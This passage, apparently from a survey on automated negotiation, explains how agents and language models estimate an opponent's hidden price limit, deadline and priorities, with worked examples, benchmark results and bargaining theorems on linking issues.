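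Rounding the same demands to 0.99 and 0.97 makes the concession appear to triple, which gives a of about 1.58 and r of about 0.62. This error of two thousandths in each demand triples the estimated limit.

The table compares the first party with another whose limit is 0.6 and whose pace is 1.57.

| Share of time passed | Demand if r = 0.2, a = 2 | Demand if r = 0.6, a = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
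| 0.2 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 0.3 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For the first 30% of the time, the demands never differ by more than 0.012. The supplier in the pump example couldn't show such a difference in its offers, because none of its 18 deals is worth between 90 and 100 points. An agent that needs the limit early has to extend the curve far beyond its data. After a fifth of the time, it must multiply the concession so far by 5^a to estimate the total concession. This factor is 25 if a is 2 and 12.5 if a is 1.57, so a modest error in a can halve the estimate. After four-fifths of the time, the factor is 1.25^a, and the same error changes the estimate by less than a tenth.

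### When the deadline is hidden too

In those examples, the agent knew the other side's deadline. Suppose instead that a pump supplier opens at 1,000 euros and uses a pace of 2, but keeps both its deadline and its limit private.

| Supplier's deadline | Supplier's limit | Price asked in round t |
|---|---|---|
| Round 15 | 775 | 1,000 − t² |
| Round 20 | 600 | 1,000 − t² |
| Round 25 | 375 | 1,000 − t² |
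| Round 30 | 100 | 1,000 − t² |

All four suppliers ask 999, 996, 991 and so on, identical to the euro, until round 15. A buyer with a limit of 700 has an agreement zone with three of them but not the fourth, and even more precise offers would not show which supplier it faces. From the offers, the buyer can infer only the pace and the total concession divided by the deadline raised to the power a. That second number depends on both the supplier's limit and its deadline, so the buyer cannot identify the limit until the offers stop falling or the supplier leaves.

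Several methods estimate an opponent's limit and deadline together. Hou, in *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, fits formulas to the opponent's past offers by non-linear regression, which searches for the values that bring the curve closest to the data. According to Baarslag and colleagues, Hou's method fits one curve for a party that reacts to time and another for a party that reacts to dwindling resources. If neither fits well enough, it treats the opponent as responding to the agent's own behaviour. Hou uses the predicted limit and deadline partly to end pointless negotiations early, so a wrong estimate can make the agent abandon a negotiation that could have ended in a deal.

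*An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning* (Yu, Ren and Zhang, 2013) combines regression with Bayes' rule. The agent divides a chart of the opponent's possible deadlines and limits into 16 to 400 cells. In each cell it picks a random point, fits the concession curve that would end there, and measures the correlation between the curve's offers and the opponent's actual offers. The agent then uses this correlation as the likelihood of the offers in Bayes' rule.

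The four suppliers in the table would all score a perfect 1 on this test. Even a wrong curve scores well, since over ten rounds a steady concession has a correlation of 0.96 with one that grows with the square of time. The agent still did better than one that never changed its pace of concession in every version of the experiment, each with 100 simulated negotiations. In one example, learning brought the price down from $48.57 to $22.34, when the seller's limit was $17.82. Yu and colleagues argue that an approximate range for the limit and deadline is good enough. That is plausible for timing the agent's own concessions, because suppliers who are hard to tell apart also make the same offers for a while. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to keep negotiating, and this experiment, too, gave every pair an agreement zone.

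An opponent that reasons about its own interests might not concede gradually. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, describe a model by Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan in which two parties with private deadlines do best to demand everything until the earlier deadline, when the party facing it concedes everything. Until then, their offers would reveal nothing about their limits.

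Fatima and colleagues study a buyer who knows only that the seller has one of two deadlines, both earlier than its own. The buyer benefits from a late agreement, so it would like its offers to reach the seller's limit only at the later deadline. But if it waits and the seller has the earlier deadline, it loses the deal. In one set of simulations, waiting was worthwhile if the chance of the earlier deadline was no more than about 30%. This threshold rose when the two deadlines were further apart.

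### Priorities from a few offers

In a negotiation over several issues, an agent sees which deals the other side proposes, but not how many points each deal is worth to that side. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), Hindriks and Tykhonov showed how an agent could estimate those points during a single negotiation, which they say typically lasts only 5 to 30 moves.

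The agent starts with a list of possible score functions. It considers every ranking of the issues by importance and turns each ranking into weights, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when there are three issues. Within each issue, it considers functions whose value rises steadily across the options, falls steadily, or peaks at one option and falls away on both sides. Mixing these functions according to their probabilities can approximate more complicated preferences.

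Each combination of a ranking and a set of shapes is one hypothesis. With n issues and m possible shapes for each, there are n! × m^n hypotheses. The pump example has three issues, so three shapes for each would give 3! × 3^3 = 162.

To compare hypotheses, the agent must estimate what each offer is worth to the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its best deal and concedes about 0.05 with each offer, so offer t is worth roughly 1 − 0.05t. The likelihood of an offer under a hypothesis follows a bell curve that peaks where the hypothesis gives the offer its assumed value. The curve is wider when the agent is less sure how fast the opponent concedes.

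Suppose the pump buyer already knows that the supplier prefers high prices, slow delivery and short warranties, and only has to learn how much each issue matters to the supplier. There are six possible rankings of the three issues. Assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The supplier makes three offers, all with a high price and a short warranty, and concedes only on delivery.

| Delivery offered | Assumed value | Value if delivery has weight 1/6 | If 1/3 | If 1/2 | Probability that delivery matters least |
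|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 96% |

The buyer learns nothing about the supplier's priorities from the opening offer, because the supplier's best deal is worth 1 under every ranking. After the supplier concedes twice on delivery, the buyer is nearly certain, correctly, that delivery is the supplier's least important issue (it carries 20 of the supplier's 100 points).

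The supplier's next offer is a middle price with slow delivery and a short warranty. The offer is worth 0.75 to the supplier if price is its most important issue, as it is here, and 0.83 if warranty comes first and price second. The buyer's model predicts 0.85, so the buyer ends up assigning a probability of 60% to the order warranty, price, delivery and only 37% to the correct order of price, warranty, delivery. If the buyer had assumed a concession of 0.08 per offer instead of 0.05, the correct order would have led by 51% to 39%. The buyer can't tell from the offers alone whether the supplier is conceding quickly on an important issue or slowly on a less important one.

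The mistake is harmless here. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent compares deals of about equal value to itself and proposes the one its model rates best for the other side. Five of the 18 deals are worth 60 points to the buyer. Both rankings put the same one first, the middle price with fast delivery and a short warranty, and it is in fact the best of the five for the supplier.

In a test with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, a dealer with this kind of model scored 0.83 and the buyer scored 0.76. A dealer that chose deals similar to the buyer's last offer, using public knowledge about which options resemble each other, scored 0.78 and the buyer 0.77. When the dealer considered only its own points, it scored 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. The buyer always used the similarity-based strategy, so the test covers only one kind of opponent.

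The full method doesn't scale, since ten issues with five shapes each would give about 35 trillion hypotheses. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also built a version that updates each weight and each issue's shape separately, using the current best guess for everything else. On a ten-issue labour negotiation with more than seven million deals, this version performed about as well as the similarity-based strategy. Without prior knowledge of the issues, it made some large moves that left both sides worse off. They left the question of how closely the learned scores matched the real ones for later work.

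### Why the limit is harder to learn than the priorities

Early offers come from the top of a party's ranking. If the supplier offers fast delivery before it offers a middle price, it has shown which concession it would rather make, whether its limit is 20 points or 70. The limit only determines which deals near the bottom of the ranking the party would accept, and it has good reason to offer those last or never.

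In the pump example, suppliers with limits of 55 and 60 can both offer deals worth 100, 90, 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60 points to themselves, in that order. The buyer could learn their priorities perfectly from these offers and still not know which supplier it faced until it proposed the deal worth 55.

If the buyer knows that a supplier follows a concession curve, the supplier's pace of concession gives some information about its limit. But with several issues, the buyer has to infer both the pace and the value the supplier places on each issue from the same offers, and a small concession could reflect either a high limit or a low weight on the issue that changed. Hindriks and Tykhonov avoid this problem by assuming that every opponent concedes at the same pace. Their model doesn't include a limit, and it predicts that any opponent will demand nothing after 20 offers.

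### What the methods have been shown to do

Baarslag and colleagues sort the field by what an agent tries to learn.

| Target | Common methods | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Bayes' rule or regression on concessions | A single issue and an assumed type of strategy |
| Deadline | The same, often estimated together with the limit | The same |
| Priorities | Bayes' rule over possible score functions, or counting which options the opponent offers most | Points usually have to add up across issues |
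| Future offers | Regression, neural networks, signal processing | A known formula or a good supply of offers |

The simplest method is counting. If an option keeps appearing in the opponent's offers, the opponent probably likes it, and if the opponent keeps changing its position on an issue, that issue probably matters little to it. Counting and Bayesian models were among the most popular ways to learn priorities in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between programs.

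Most evidence that learning helps comes from the value of agents' deals or the share of talks that end in agreement. Baarslag and colleagues found no study that directly measured the accuracy of estimated limits or deadlines. They also found that most researchers had tested their models in their own setting against their own baseline, so the methods can't be ranked. For limits, they recommend reporting errors with their sign, because the direction matters. A buyer that overestimates the seller's limit pays too much, while one that underestimates it may hold out for a price the seller can't accept.

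The gains that researchers reported are often real but depend on the setting. Agents from Ioannis Papaioannou and colleagues predicted the opponent's last offer so that they could make an acceptable bid in the final round. This significantly raised the share of single-issue talks that ended in a deal. In the 2011 competition, an agent that forecast how much the opponent would concede came third. It did much better than the others in large negotiations but was only average in small ones.

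Some agents predict the best offer they are likely to receive at each point in time and set their own pace of concession accordingly, rather than estimate the opponent's limit. This requires less evidence, since an agent can forecast the next few offers well while knowing very little about where the opponent will stop conceding. However, the forecast doesn't show whether an acceptable deal exists that the opponent hasn't yet offered.

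How to estimate an arbitrary opponent's limit when there are several issues was still an open problem in the survey. More recent work has taken it up. Organisers of a 2024 contest gave agents each other's priorities and hid only the limits, and researchers have begun to use language models to extract evidence from what the parties say as well as what they offer.

### Planning offers around one's own limit

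An agent's own limit should also affect what it proposes, well before anyone offers it a deal near that limit. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives an example in which Bo wants to have dinner with Ace and has time for only one proposal. If they don't agree, Bo either gets nothing or eats a meal from the freezer that is worth 0.2.

| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected value with nothing to fall back on | Expected value with the freezer meal |
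|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | **0.34** |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.27** | 0.29 |

If Bo has no fallback, Bo should propose fast food, which Ace will probably accept. If Bo can fall back on the freezer meal, a refusal does less harm, and the best proposal is sushi. The best proposal switches from fast food to sushi once the fallback is worth more than about 0.13.

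When there is time for several proposals, Bo has to choose which ones to make and in what order. The algorithm MIA-RVelous starts with the fallback and adds whichever proposal raises the expected value most. It then sorts the chosen proposals from best to worst for Bo, and repeats until it has filled every round. Florijn and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible sequence. The number of steps grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of deals. For five proposals from the 18 pump deals, that is on the order of 1,600 steps, while checking every possible sequence would mean evaluating more than a million.

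With two proposals, Bo should open with sushi whether or not there is food in the freezer. If Ace refuses, Bo should propose fast food when the freezer is empty and Italian when it is not. Ace could therefore infer something about Bo's fallback only from the second proposal.

The proof requires that Ace's chances of accepting each option stay fixed. This poorly describes a party with a hidden limit, because its answers are linked. If a supplier refuses a deal worth 55 points to it, it should also refuse one worth 50, but the formula would leave the second deal's chance of acceptance unchanged. An agent could update the chances after each refusal and plan again, but the guarantee doesn't cover that procedure. The agent would also need a model of how much a refusal reveals about the limit, and the offers supply very little of that information until late in the talks.

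## Language models haggling over a hidden price limit

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a language model can negotiate without a formula for how the other side concedes. Its prompt states its own price limit and some advice, and it replies to the other side's offers and messages. Bergemann and colleagues tested how well this works by having five leading models from 2025 haggle over household goods, in every pairing and in both roles, for 15,000 negotiations.

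### Offers that bind and messages that don't

In ordinary conversation, it can be hard to tell whether a price is an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave the models separate commands for making an offer, answering one, sending a message, looking up the item's past high and low prices, and quitting. Only the offer command commits a model to a price, so a program can work out what each side gained and whether a deal broke either side's limit.

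Models can write anything in a message, so a stated limit may be false. In a sample transcript about a used laptop, the seller's limit is $1,100 and the buyer's is $850. Each side states its true limit, and the buyer quits. A buyer with a limit of $1,200 could also have claimed that its limit was $850.

The seller posts the first price, the two sides take turns, and the talks stop after ten rounds, with no penalty for reaching a deal later within that limit. The researchers drew the seller's limit from 60–90% of the item's past low price, and the buyer's from 40% of the low to a little above the past high. For a second-hand item advertised at $100, they took the low to be $50, so the seller's limit is between $30 and $45 and the buyer's is between $20 and $105. About four in five pairs of limits drawn this way have an agreement zone, and those zones average $34 wide.

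Each pairing negotiated over 400 items with an agreement zone and 200 without one. The first four results columns in the table cover the items with a zone.

| Model | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Sold at a loss when no zone existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47% | 77% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 45% | 73% | 0.7% |
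| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34% | 58% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24% | 58% | 1.9% |

Overall, the models missed 6.1% of the deals that were possible. Larsen's car dealers missed 21–26%, and the eBay bargainers missed at least 37% for the median product. But the models had an easier task, because agreement zones were wide, delay carried no penalty and there was nobody else to deal with.

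### Finding a limit by lowering the price

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the gains in both roles and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs.

For the same $100 item, a seller with a limit of $37.50 opens at about $114 if it asks for three times its limit, which is more than any buyer would pay. If it asks for twice its limit, it opens at about $78 and can never charge more than that, although 40% of the buyers it could trade with have higher limits.

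A high opening price would lose deals if the seller kept to it, but o3 lowered its price by an average of 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, the fastest of the five sellers. At that pace the price goes from $114 to $72, $53, $44 and $41, so even a buyer with a limit of $42 eventually gets an offer it can accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and closed the fewest deals.

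This is the screening process described earlier for a seller facing refusals, and the seller doesn't need to estimate the buyer's limit to use it. But the price it reaches also depends on how firmly the buyer bargains. o3 took 88% of the gains from trade when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% when it sold to a copy of itself, although both buyers had the same limits for the same items. Flash raised its offer by 67% of the remaining distance to its limit each round. A buyer who expected fast price cuts and lost nothing by waiting would have held out, as in Coase's argument about the monopolist.

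Conceding quickly did not get Flash more deals either. As a buyer, it ended talks soonest and missed 13.6% of the available agreements, more than any other model.

The evidence for the strategy has limits. The prompts recommended high openings and gradual concessions, and the five models differ in many ways besides their opening prices. In Camerer and colleagues' ten-second pie experiment, people who opened higher lost deals.

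### Deals that should not happen

When an agreement zone existed, each model accepted a price beyond its own limit in fewer than 1% of its negotiations. In the 5,000 negotiations without a zone, sellers accepted a price below their limit about 55 times, and buyers accepted one above theirs about eight times. The prompts had told the models to check every deal against their limit before accepting.

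Fifty of the 55 sales at a loss were to o3. GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of their negotiations with no agreement zone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, but o3 never sold to itself at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a strong buyer putting pressure on weaker sellers. Some people in the laboratory also sold at a loss.

The car-auction and eBay studies treated every sale as proof that an agreement zone existed. That assumption would rarely be wrong across the whole tournament, but when o3 was the buyer and GPT-4.1 the seller, about one deal in 18 took place where no zone existed.

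### Training a model to hold out, then to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small versions of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. They then learned by trial and error against GPT-4.1, earning up to 1 point for their share of the gains (zero without a deal) and up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers.

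The table shows how they did as sellers against GPT-4.1. Overall take is the deal rate multiplied by the share.

| Seller | Deals when a zone existed | Share of gains per deal | Overall take | Sold at a loss when no zone existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 80% | 33% | 26% | 4.0% |
| 8B, after imitation | 70% | 61% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 8B, after trial and error | 78% | 32% | 25% | 4.0% |
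| 14B, untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0.0% |
| 14B, after imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% | 0.25% |
| 14B, after trial and error | 99% | 40% | 40% | 0.25% |

The models learned through imitation to hold out for better terms, but the second stage of training undid most of this. The researchers attribute the reversal to the outcome reward, which was zero for walking away or for a deal at a loss, but positive for any other deal, even a poor one. The model therefore had no incentive to walk away rather than accept a loss. Against o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained with, the 8B seller ended up accepting losses in 6.5% of negotiations without an agreement zone, more than before any training.

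This explains the 14B seller well, since closing more deals raised its overall take from 29% to 40%. It doesn't explain why the 8B seller's take fell from 43% to 25%, since a higher take also earned more reward. The points for valid commands and consistency, or unstable training, may have contributed. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit, but haven't yet tested it.

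### Scoring the estimate apart from the price

None of these results show whether a model inferred the other side's limit, since it could have got a good price just by conceding little. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations with a test called TERMS-Bench. A program plays the other side, using a hidden limit, a hidden degree of urgency and one of three hidden stances (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Each round, the model being tested reports its estimates of the limit, urgency and stance.

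When the program is selling, its next price is

last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise

Here λ is the share of the remaining distance it gives up. λ starts from 0.12, rises by up to 0.28 with urgency, and also depends on the stance and on how much the buyer has recently conceded. Unlike the concession curve in the previous section, the formula has no fixed end point at the deadline.

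Suppose the limit is 600, the last price was 1,000, and each cut is a fraction λ of the remaining distance to the limit, with λ staying at 0.26. The next two prices are 896 and 819, which are cuts of 104 and 77. The second cut is 74% of the first, so a buyer who knew the formula could work out that λ is 0.26. Dividing 104 by 0.26 gives a distance of 400 from the starting price, and therefore a limit of 600. But if noise had made the second cut 80, the same calculation would give a limit of about 550. The models also don't have the formula. A second language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

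Thirteen models, most of them among the strongest available in spring 2026, each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no agreement zone. The table covers seven of the models and a simple rule-based negotiator that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. Failed negotiations count as zero in the share of the gains.

| Negotiator | Deals when a zone existed | Share of gains | Error in estimates |
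|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | none |

The error is the average of three scores, for the limit (as a fraction of the price range), the urgency and the stance. If limits and urgency were spread evenly over their ranges, an agent that always guessed the middle and gave the three stances equal probability would have an error of about 0.28. The models did a little better, but most of their error came from the stance, so the average is only a loose guide to how well they estimated the limit.

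Models with more accurate estimates of the hidden limit did not get better prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates of all thirteen models but took only a middling share of the gains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and took a larger share. The strong models' estimation errors stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds.

### What models did with better information

Zhang and colleagues wrote the program that the models bargained against, so they could calculate the correct probabilities for its hidden traits after every offer. They also calculated a near-optimal strategy against it as a reference. They then replayed the negotiations, first giving each model the correct probabilities and later the program's true price limit, urgency and stance.

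The probabilities alone closed 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the reference, and 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. The true values helped the strong models far more, closing a further 82% of the gap for Grok 4.20 and taking Opus 4.7 past the reference. Even with the true values, GPT-4o-mini still had nearly all of its gap left.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have trouble making good decisions while the limit is uncertain. The comparison with their reference strategy supports this, because that strategy uses the same probabilities and has no access to the true limit either. However, it is given the formula, so part of its advantage comes from predicting how the program will respond to each offer.

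The tone of the program's messages reflected its true stance in some versions and stayed neutral in matching versions. All thirteen models got a smaller share, by up to six percentage points, when the tone reflected the program's stance. Friendly messages seem to have led them to concede too much.

With no agreement zone, twelve of the thirteen models made no deals at all, and the other made one deal in 600 negotiations. This error rate is lower than in the model-against-model tournament, but only the tested model could make the mistake here, because the program never trades beyond its limit. The share of these negotiations that the tested model itself quit ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the model. In the rest, the program walked away or the rounds ran out. A model that waits for either of these avoids a loss but may not have recognised that no deal was possible.

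### Is a formula a fair test?

The program has the advantage that its limit is known and it follows the same rules with every model. But Zhang and colleagues built it to diagnose weaknesses, and didn't estimate its behaviour from how people behave. A real seller may stop conceding far above its limit, or change its offers when it suspects that the buyer is using them to infer that limit. The program, by contrast, keeps moving towards its limit on average and walks away only from offers it can't accept.

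A poor score is also ambiguous, because a model might misjudge the program by expecting a more human opponent, yet still judge people well. The finding that correct probabilities barely helped seems more likely to carry over to bargaining with people than the ranking of the models, since it concerns how models use an estimate rather than how they form one.

A second version of the test uses price histories from Amazon and tells the model each product's reference price. Whenever an agreement zone exists, the rules put the seller's limit at or below that price and the buyer's at or above it. Whenever none exists, they do the reverse. This gives away the answer, because a buyer could tell whether a deal was possible by comparing its own limit with the reference price. All eleven models tested avoided every bad deal in this version. The researchers suggest that the product details made hopeless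 cases easier to recognise, but comparing the two prices would have been enough to identify them.

The Amazon version was still harder in one respect, because the typical zone covered 1.3% of the allowed price range, compared with about 25% in the original. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the gains held at 71%, but Kimi K2.6's fell from 60% to 50% and GPT-4o-mini's from 19% to 9%. In the original version, the models also did worse when the zone was narrow, when they were under more time pressure or when the program was more aggressive. Opus 4.6's share fell from 78% in the easiest fifth of the negotiations to 45% in the hardest fifth.

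Neither this test nor the tournament put a model against a person, and newer models have since overtaken those in both.

### When every round costs something

In the tournament, a model lost nothing by taking several rounds to find an acceptable price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, penalized delay. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate 9,840 supply contracts, and compared the results with an equilibrium in which the seller updates its beliefs about the buyer by Bayes' rule. The buyer privately knows how strong demand is, and the two sides must agree on a quantity and a payment. The most the buyer would pay depends on the quantity, so its hidden limit is not a single price.

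The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible gains before counting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and lost 21–34% of the possible gains to delay, depending on how patient the parties were. If each round of delay cut a contract's value by a tenth, for example, a deal in the third round would be worth 81% of the same deal in the first.

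The prompts gave the models the payoff formulas, the probabilities of each level of demand and the cost of waiting, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the slowness. Weak models don't explain it either, because the strongest ones took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75). The strongest also found better contracts, with 98.9% of the possible gains against 91.0%. They seem to have searched by making proposals and learning from refusals, whereas the equilibrium relies on a calculation made in advance. Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test, and the real cost may be much smaller for programs that can exchange offers in seconds.

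Weaker models also signed contracts they should have refused. One side lost money in 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, 0.6% of the middle group's and none of the strongest group's. A completed contract between the weakest models is therefore poor evidence that both sides gained.

Liang and Xu set the models' patience by stating in each prompt how much a party lost by waiting. This figure accounted for 90% of the variation in the split of gains that they could attribute to their design. A firm could therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the firm lost less by waiting than it does. An opponent who treated the agent's refusals as evidence about the firm's limit would then be misled.

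## Bargaining over many issues at once: a theorem and its laboratory tests

In a supply contract with a hundred items, each side has a hundred values to hide, but surprises on different items tend to cancel out, and the two sides can sometimes use this to their advantage. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that when the parties settle enough independent issues together, hidden values cause almost no loss per issue.

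Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, as in the sealed-bid game. The gain from an item is the value minus the cost if that is positive, and zero otherwise. It averages 1/6, and its square averages 1/12, so its variance is 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18 and its standard deviation is 0.24. With n independent items, the average total gain is n times as large as for one item, but the standard deviation is only √n times as large.

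| Items | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 141% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 24 | 1.4% |

With 100 items, the total will usually lie between 12 and 21, but the parties still don't know which items to trade. About half are worth trading, and whether a given item is one of them is as uncertain as it would be on its own.

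### A quota on claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein's method limits how often a party can make each claim. In their bargaining example, the seller's value for an item is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. The aim is to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, at a price midway between the two values.

With one item, a buyer gains by understating its value, as in the sealed-bid game. If the item is worth 1 to the buyer and the seller is honest, a buyer who reports 1 always gets the item, at an average price of 0.75, for an average gain of 0.25. A buyer who reports 0.6 gets it only 60% of the time, but at an average price of 0.45, for an average gain of 0.33 over all attempts.

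Now suppose there are 100 items, and each party must report each of its five possible values exactly 20 times. A buyer who reports 0.6 for an item worth 1 must use the spare report of 1 on another item, say one worth 0.6. It always buys that item, at an average price of 0.75, and loses 0.15. The buyer gains 0.33 − 0.15 = 0.18 from the two lies, but would gain 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 by reporting both values honestly.

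The swap doesn't save the buyer any money, because a report of 1 costs 0.75 on average and a report of 0.6 costs 0.27 (a price of 0.45, paid 60% of the time), whichever items the buyer uses them on. The buyer can only choose which items get the high reports, so it does best to give them to the items it values most.

The quota forces some lies, because a buyer will rarely have exactly 20 items at each value. On average it has to misreport about 8 items in 100, but only about 80 in 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that with n issues, the share of forced lies, and with it the loss per issue, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. They also show that every equilibrium approaches the target as issues are added, so the result doesn't depend on the parties settling on the honest equilibrium. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected the original paper's definition of approximate honesty,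 and the theorem still holds. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the quota for bargaining so that the loss shrinks exponentially.

A seller might still happen to value all 500 items at 0.7 or more, and the quota would then make it sell many of them at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each party cancel after the reports are in, but only if it cancels everything.

That restriction is necessary. Suppose a buyer values three items at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 but reports 0.6, 0.2 and 1. Honest reports would earn it 0.35. The false reports earn 0.33 and 0.09 on the first two items and lose 0.55 on the third, for a total of −0.13. If the buyer could cancel single purchases, it would cancel the third and keep 0.42, so it would gain by placing high reports on items it values little.

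### Packages without a referee

In real negotiations, nobody imposes a quota or knows the right frequencies. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, asked whether ordinary offers and counteroffers could work as well as a quota.

In their example, Alice has four rugs to sell to Bob. Each is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to him, and each of the four possible combinations occurs once, in an unknown order. Alice should sell every rug except the one worth 8 to her and 2 to him. The gains are 2, 10 and 2, so both know that the total is 14, but neither knows which three rugs to trade.

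Suppose Alice offers Bob the two rugs she values at 0 plus either one of the others, for 15. One of these packages is worth 22 to Bob and the other 14, so he takes the first and gains 7. Alice gives up rugs she values at 8, so she also gains 7. Bob chose the package that benefits them both, although Alice never learned his values.

If she had to price each rug separately, she could sell the two she values at 0 right away only by asking 2 or less for each, because Bob values one at 2 and the other at 10 and she doesn't know which is which. She would rather ask more, sell the one he values at 10, and come back to the other later. Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of item-by-item bargaining loses some value through this kind of delay.

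With package offers, every equilibrium is efficient if both sides know the total gain. They agree at once and divide the total as Rubinstein's two bargainers with known limits would. If a round of delay costs each of them 10%, whoever makes the first offer gets 14/1.9, or about 7.4. The proof requires that each party can ask for a fixed overall gain and let the other choose the items. Alice can do this by stating what each rug is worth to her and asking for 7 on top. If she overstated the value of a rug, Bob would either leave out one that should have been traded or find no deal in the offer that benefits him.

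Stating values also keeps the offers short. Twenty rugs can be combined into more than a million packages, but Alice needs only 21 numbers to price them all.

The theorem assumes that both sides know the total exactly, but with independent items they know it only roughly. Jackson and colleagues found that even a tiny doubt can delay trade. Suppose Bob values a rug at 10 and is almost sure that Alice values it at 8. If her value were certain to be 8, they would trade at once at 9. But if there is any chance that she values it at 0, there is also an equilibrium in which her first offer fails and they trade a round later, which in the example loses a fifth of the gains. She opens at 10 because Bob would take any other opening price as proof that her value was 0. Jackson and colleagues remove such equilibria by assuming that everybody makes occasional random mistakes, so that Bob can't draw extreme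 conclusions from one odd offer. Their result for a nearly known total depends on this assumption, which is reasonable.

They suggest that the theory may help explain why strikes are rare. Since 1990, American workers have lost an average of only about 20 minutes a year each to strikes, although labour contracts cover wages, pensions, sick days, safety rules and much else. A union and a firm may have a good idea of what a contract is worth overall but know little about what the other side would give for each clause. Other explanations, including the cost of striking, would also fit this figure.

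The potential gain from linking also varies. For a single rug, the best possible procedure loses 1/6 out of an expected 3.5, or under 5%. Sonnenschein, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, give the same proportional loss on a larger scale, 10/3 out of 70. The corresponding loss in the sealed-bid game was 15.6%.

### Settling the pump contract issue by issue

Negotiators can also lose value by separating issues when there is no money to divide. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, compares three procedures: bargaining over complete packages, discussing all the issues in parallel but settling each independently, and taking the issues one after another. In their model, each party is unsure of the other's deadline, and the package procedure is best for both.

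For example, suppose the supplier and the buyer in the pump contract try to compromise on each issue separately, choosing a middle price and medium delivery. Warranty has only two options, so one side has to get its preferred option.

| Deal | Supplier's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle price, medium delivery, short warranty | 65 | 40 |
| High price, fast delivery, short warranty | 80 | 40 |
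| Middle price, medium delivery, long warranty | 35 | 60 |
| Middle price, fast delivery, short warranty | 55 | 60 |

Whichever side gets its way on the warranty, another deal is better for the supplier and no worse for the buyer. With limits of 55 and 60, the only feasible deal gives the buyer everything it wants on delivery and the supplier everything it wants on the warranty. A negotiator who insists on meeting halfway on each issue will never propose that deal.

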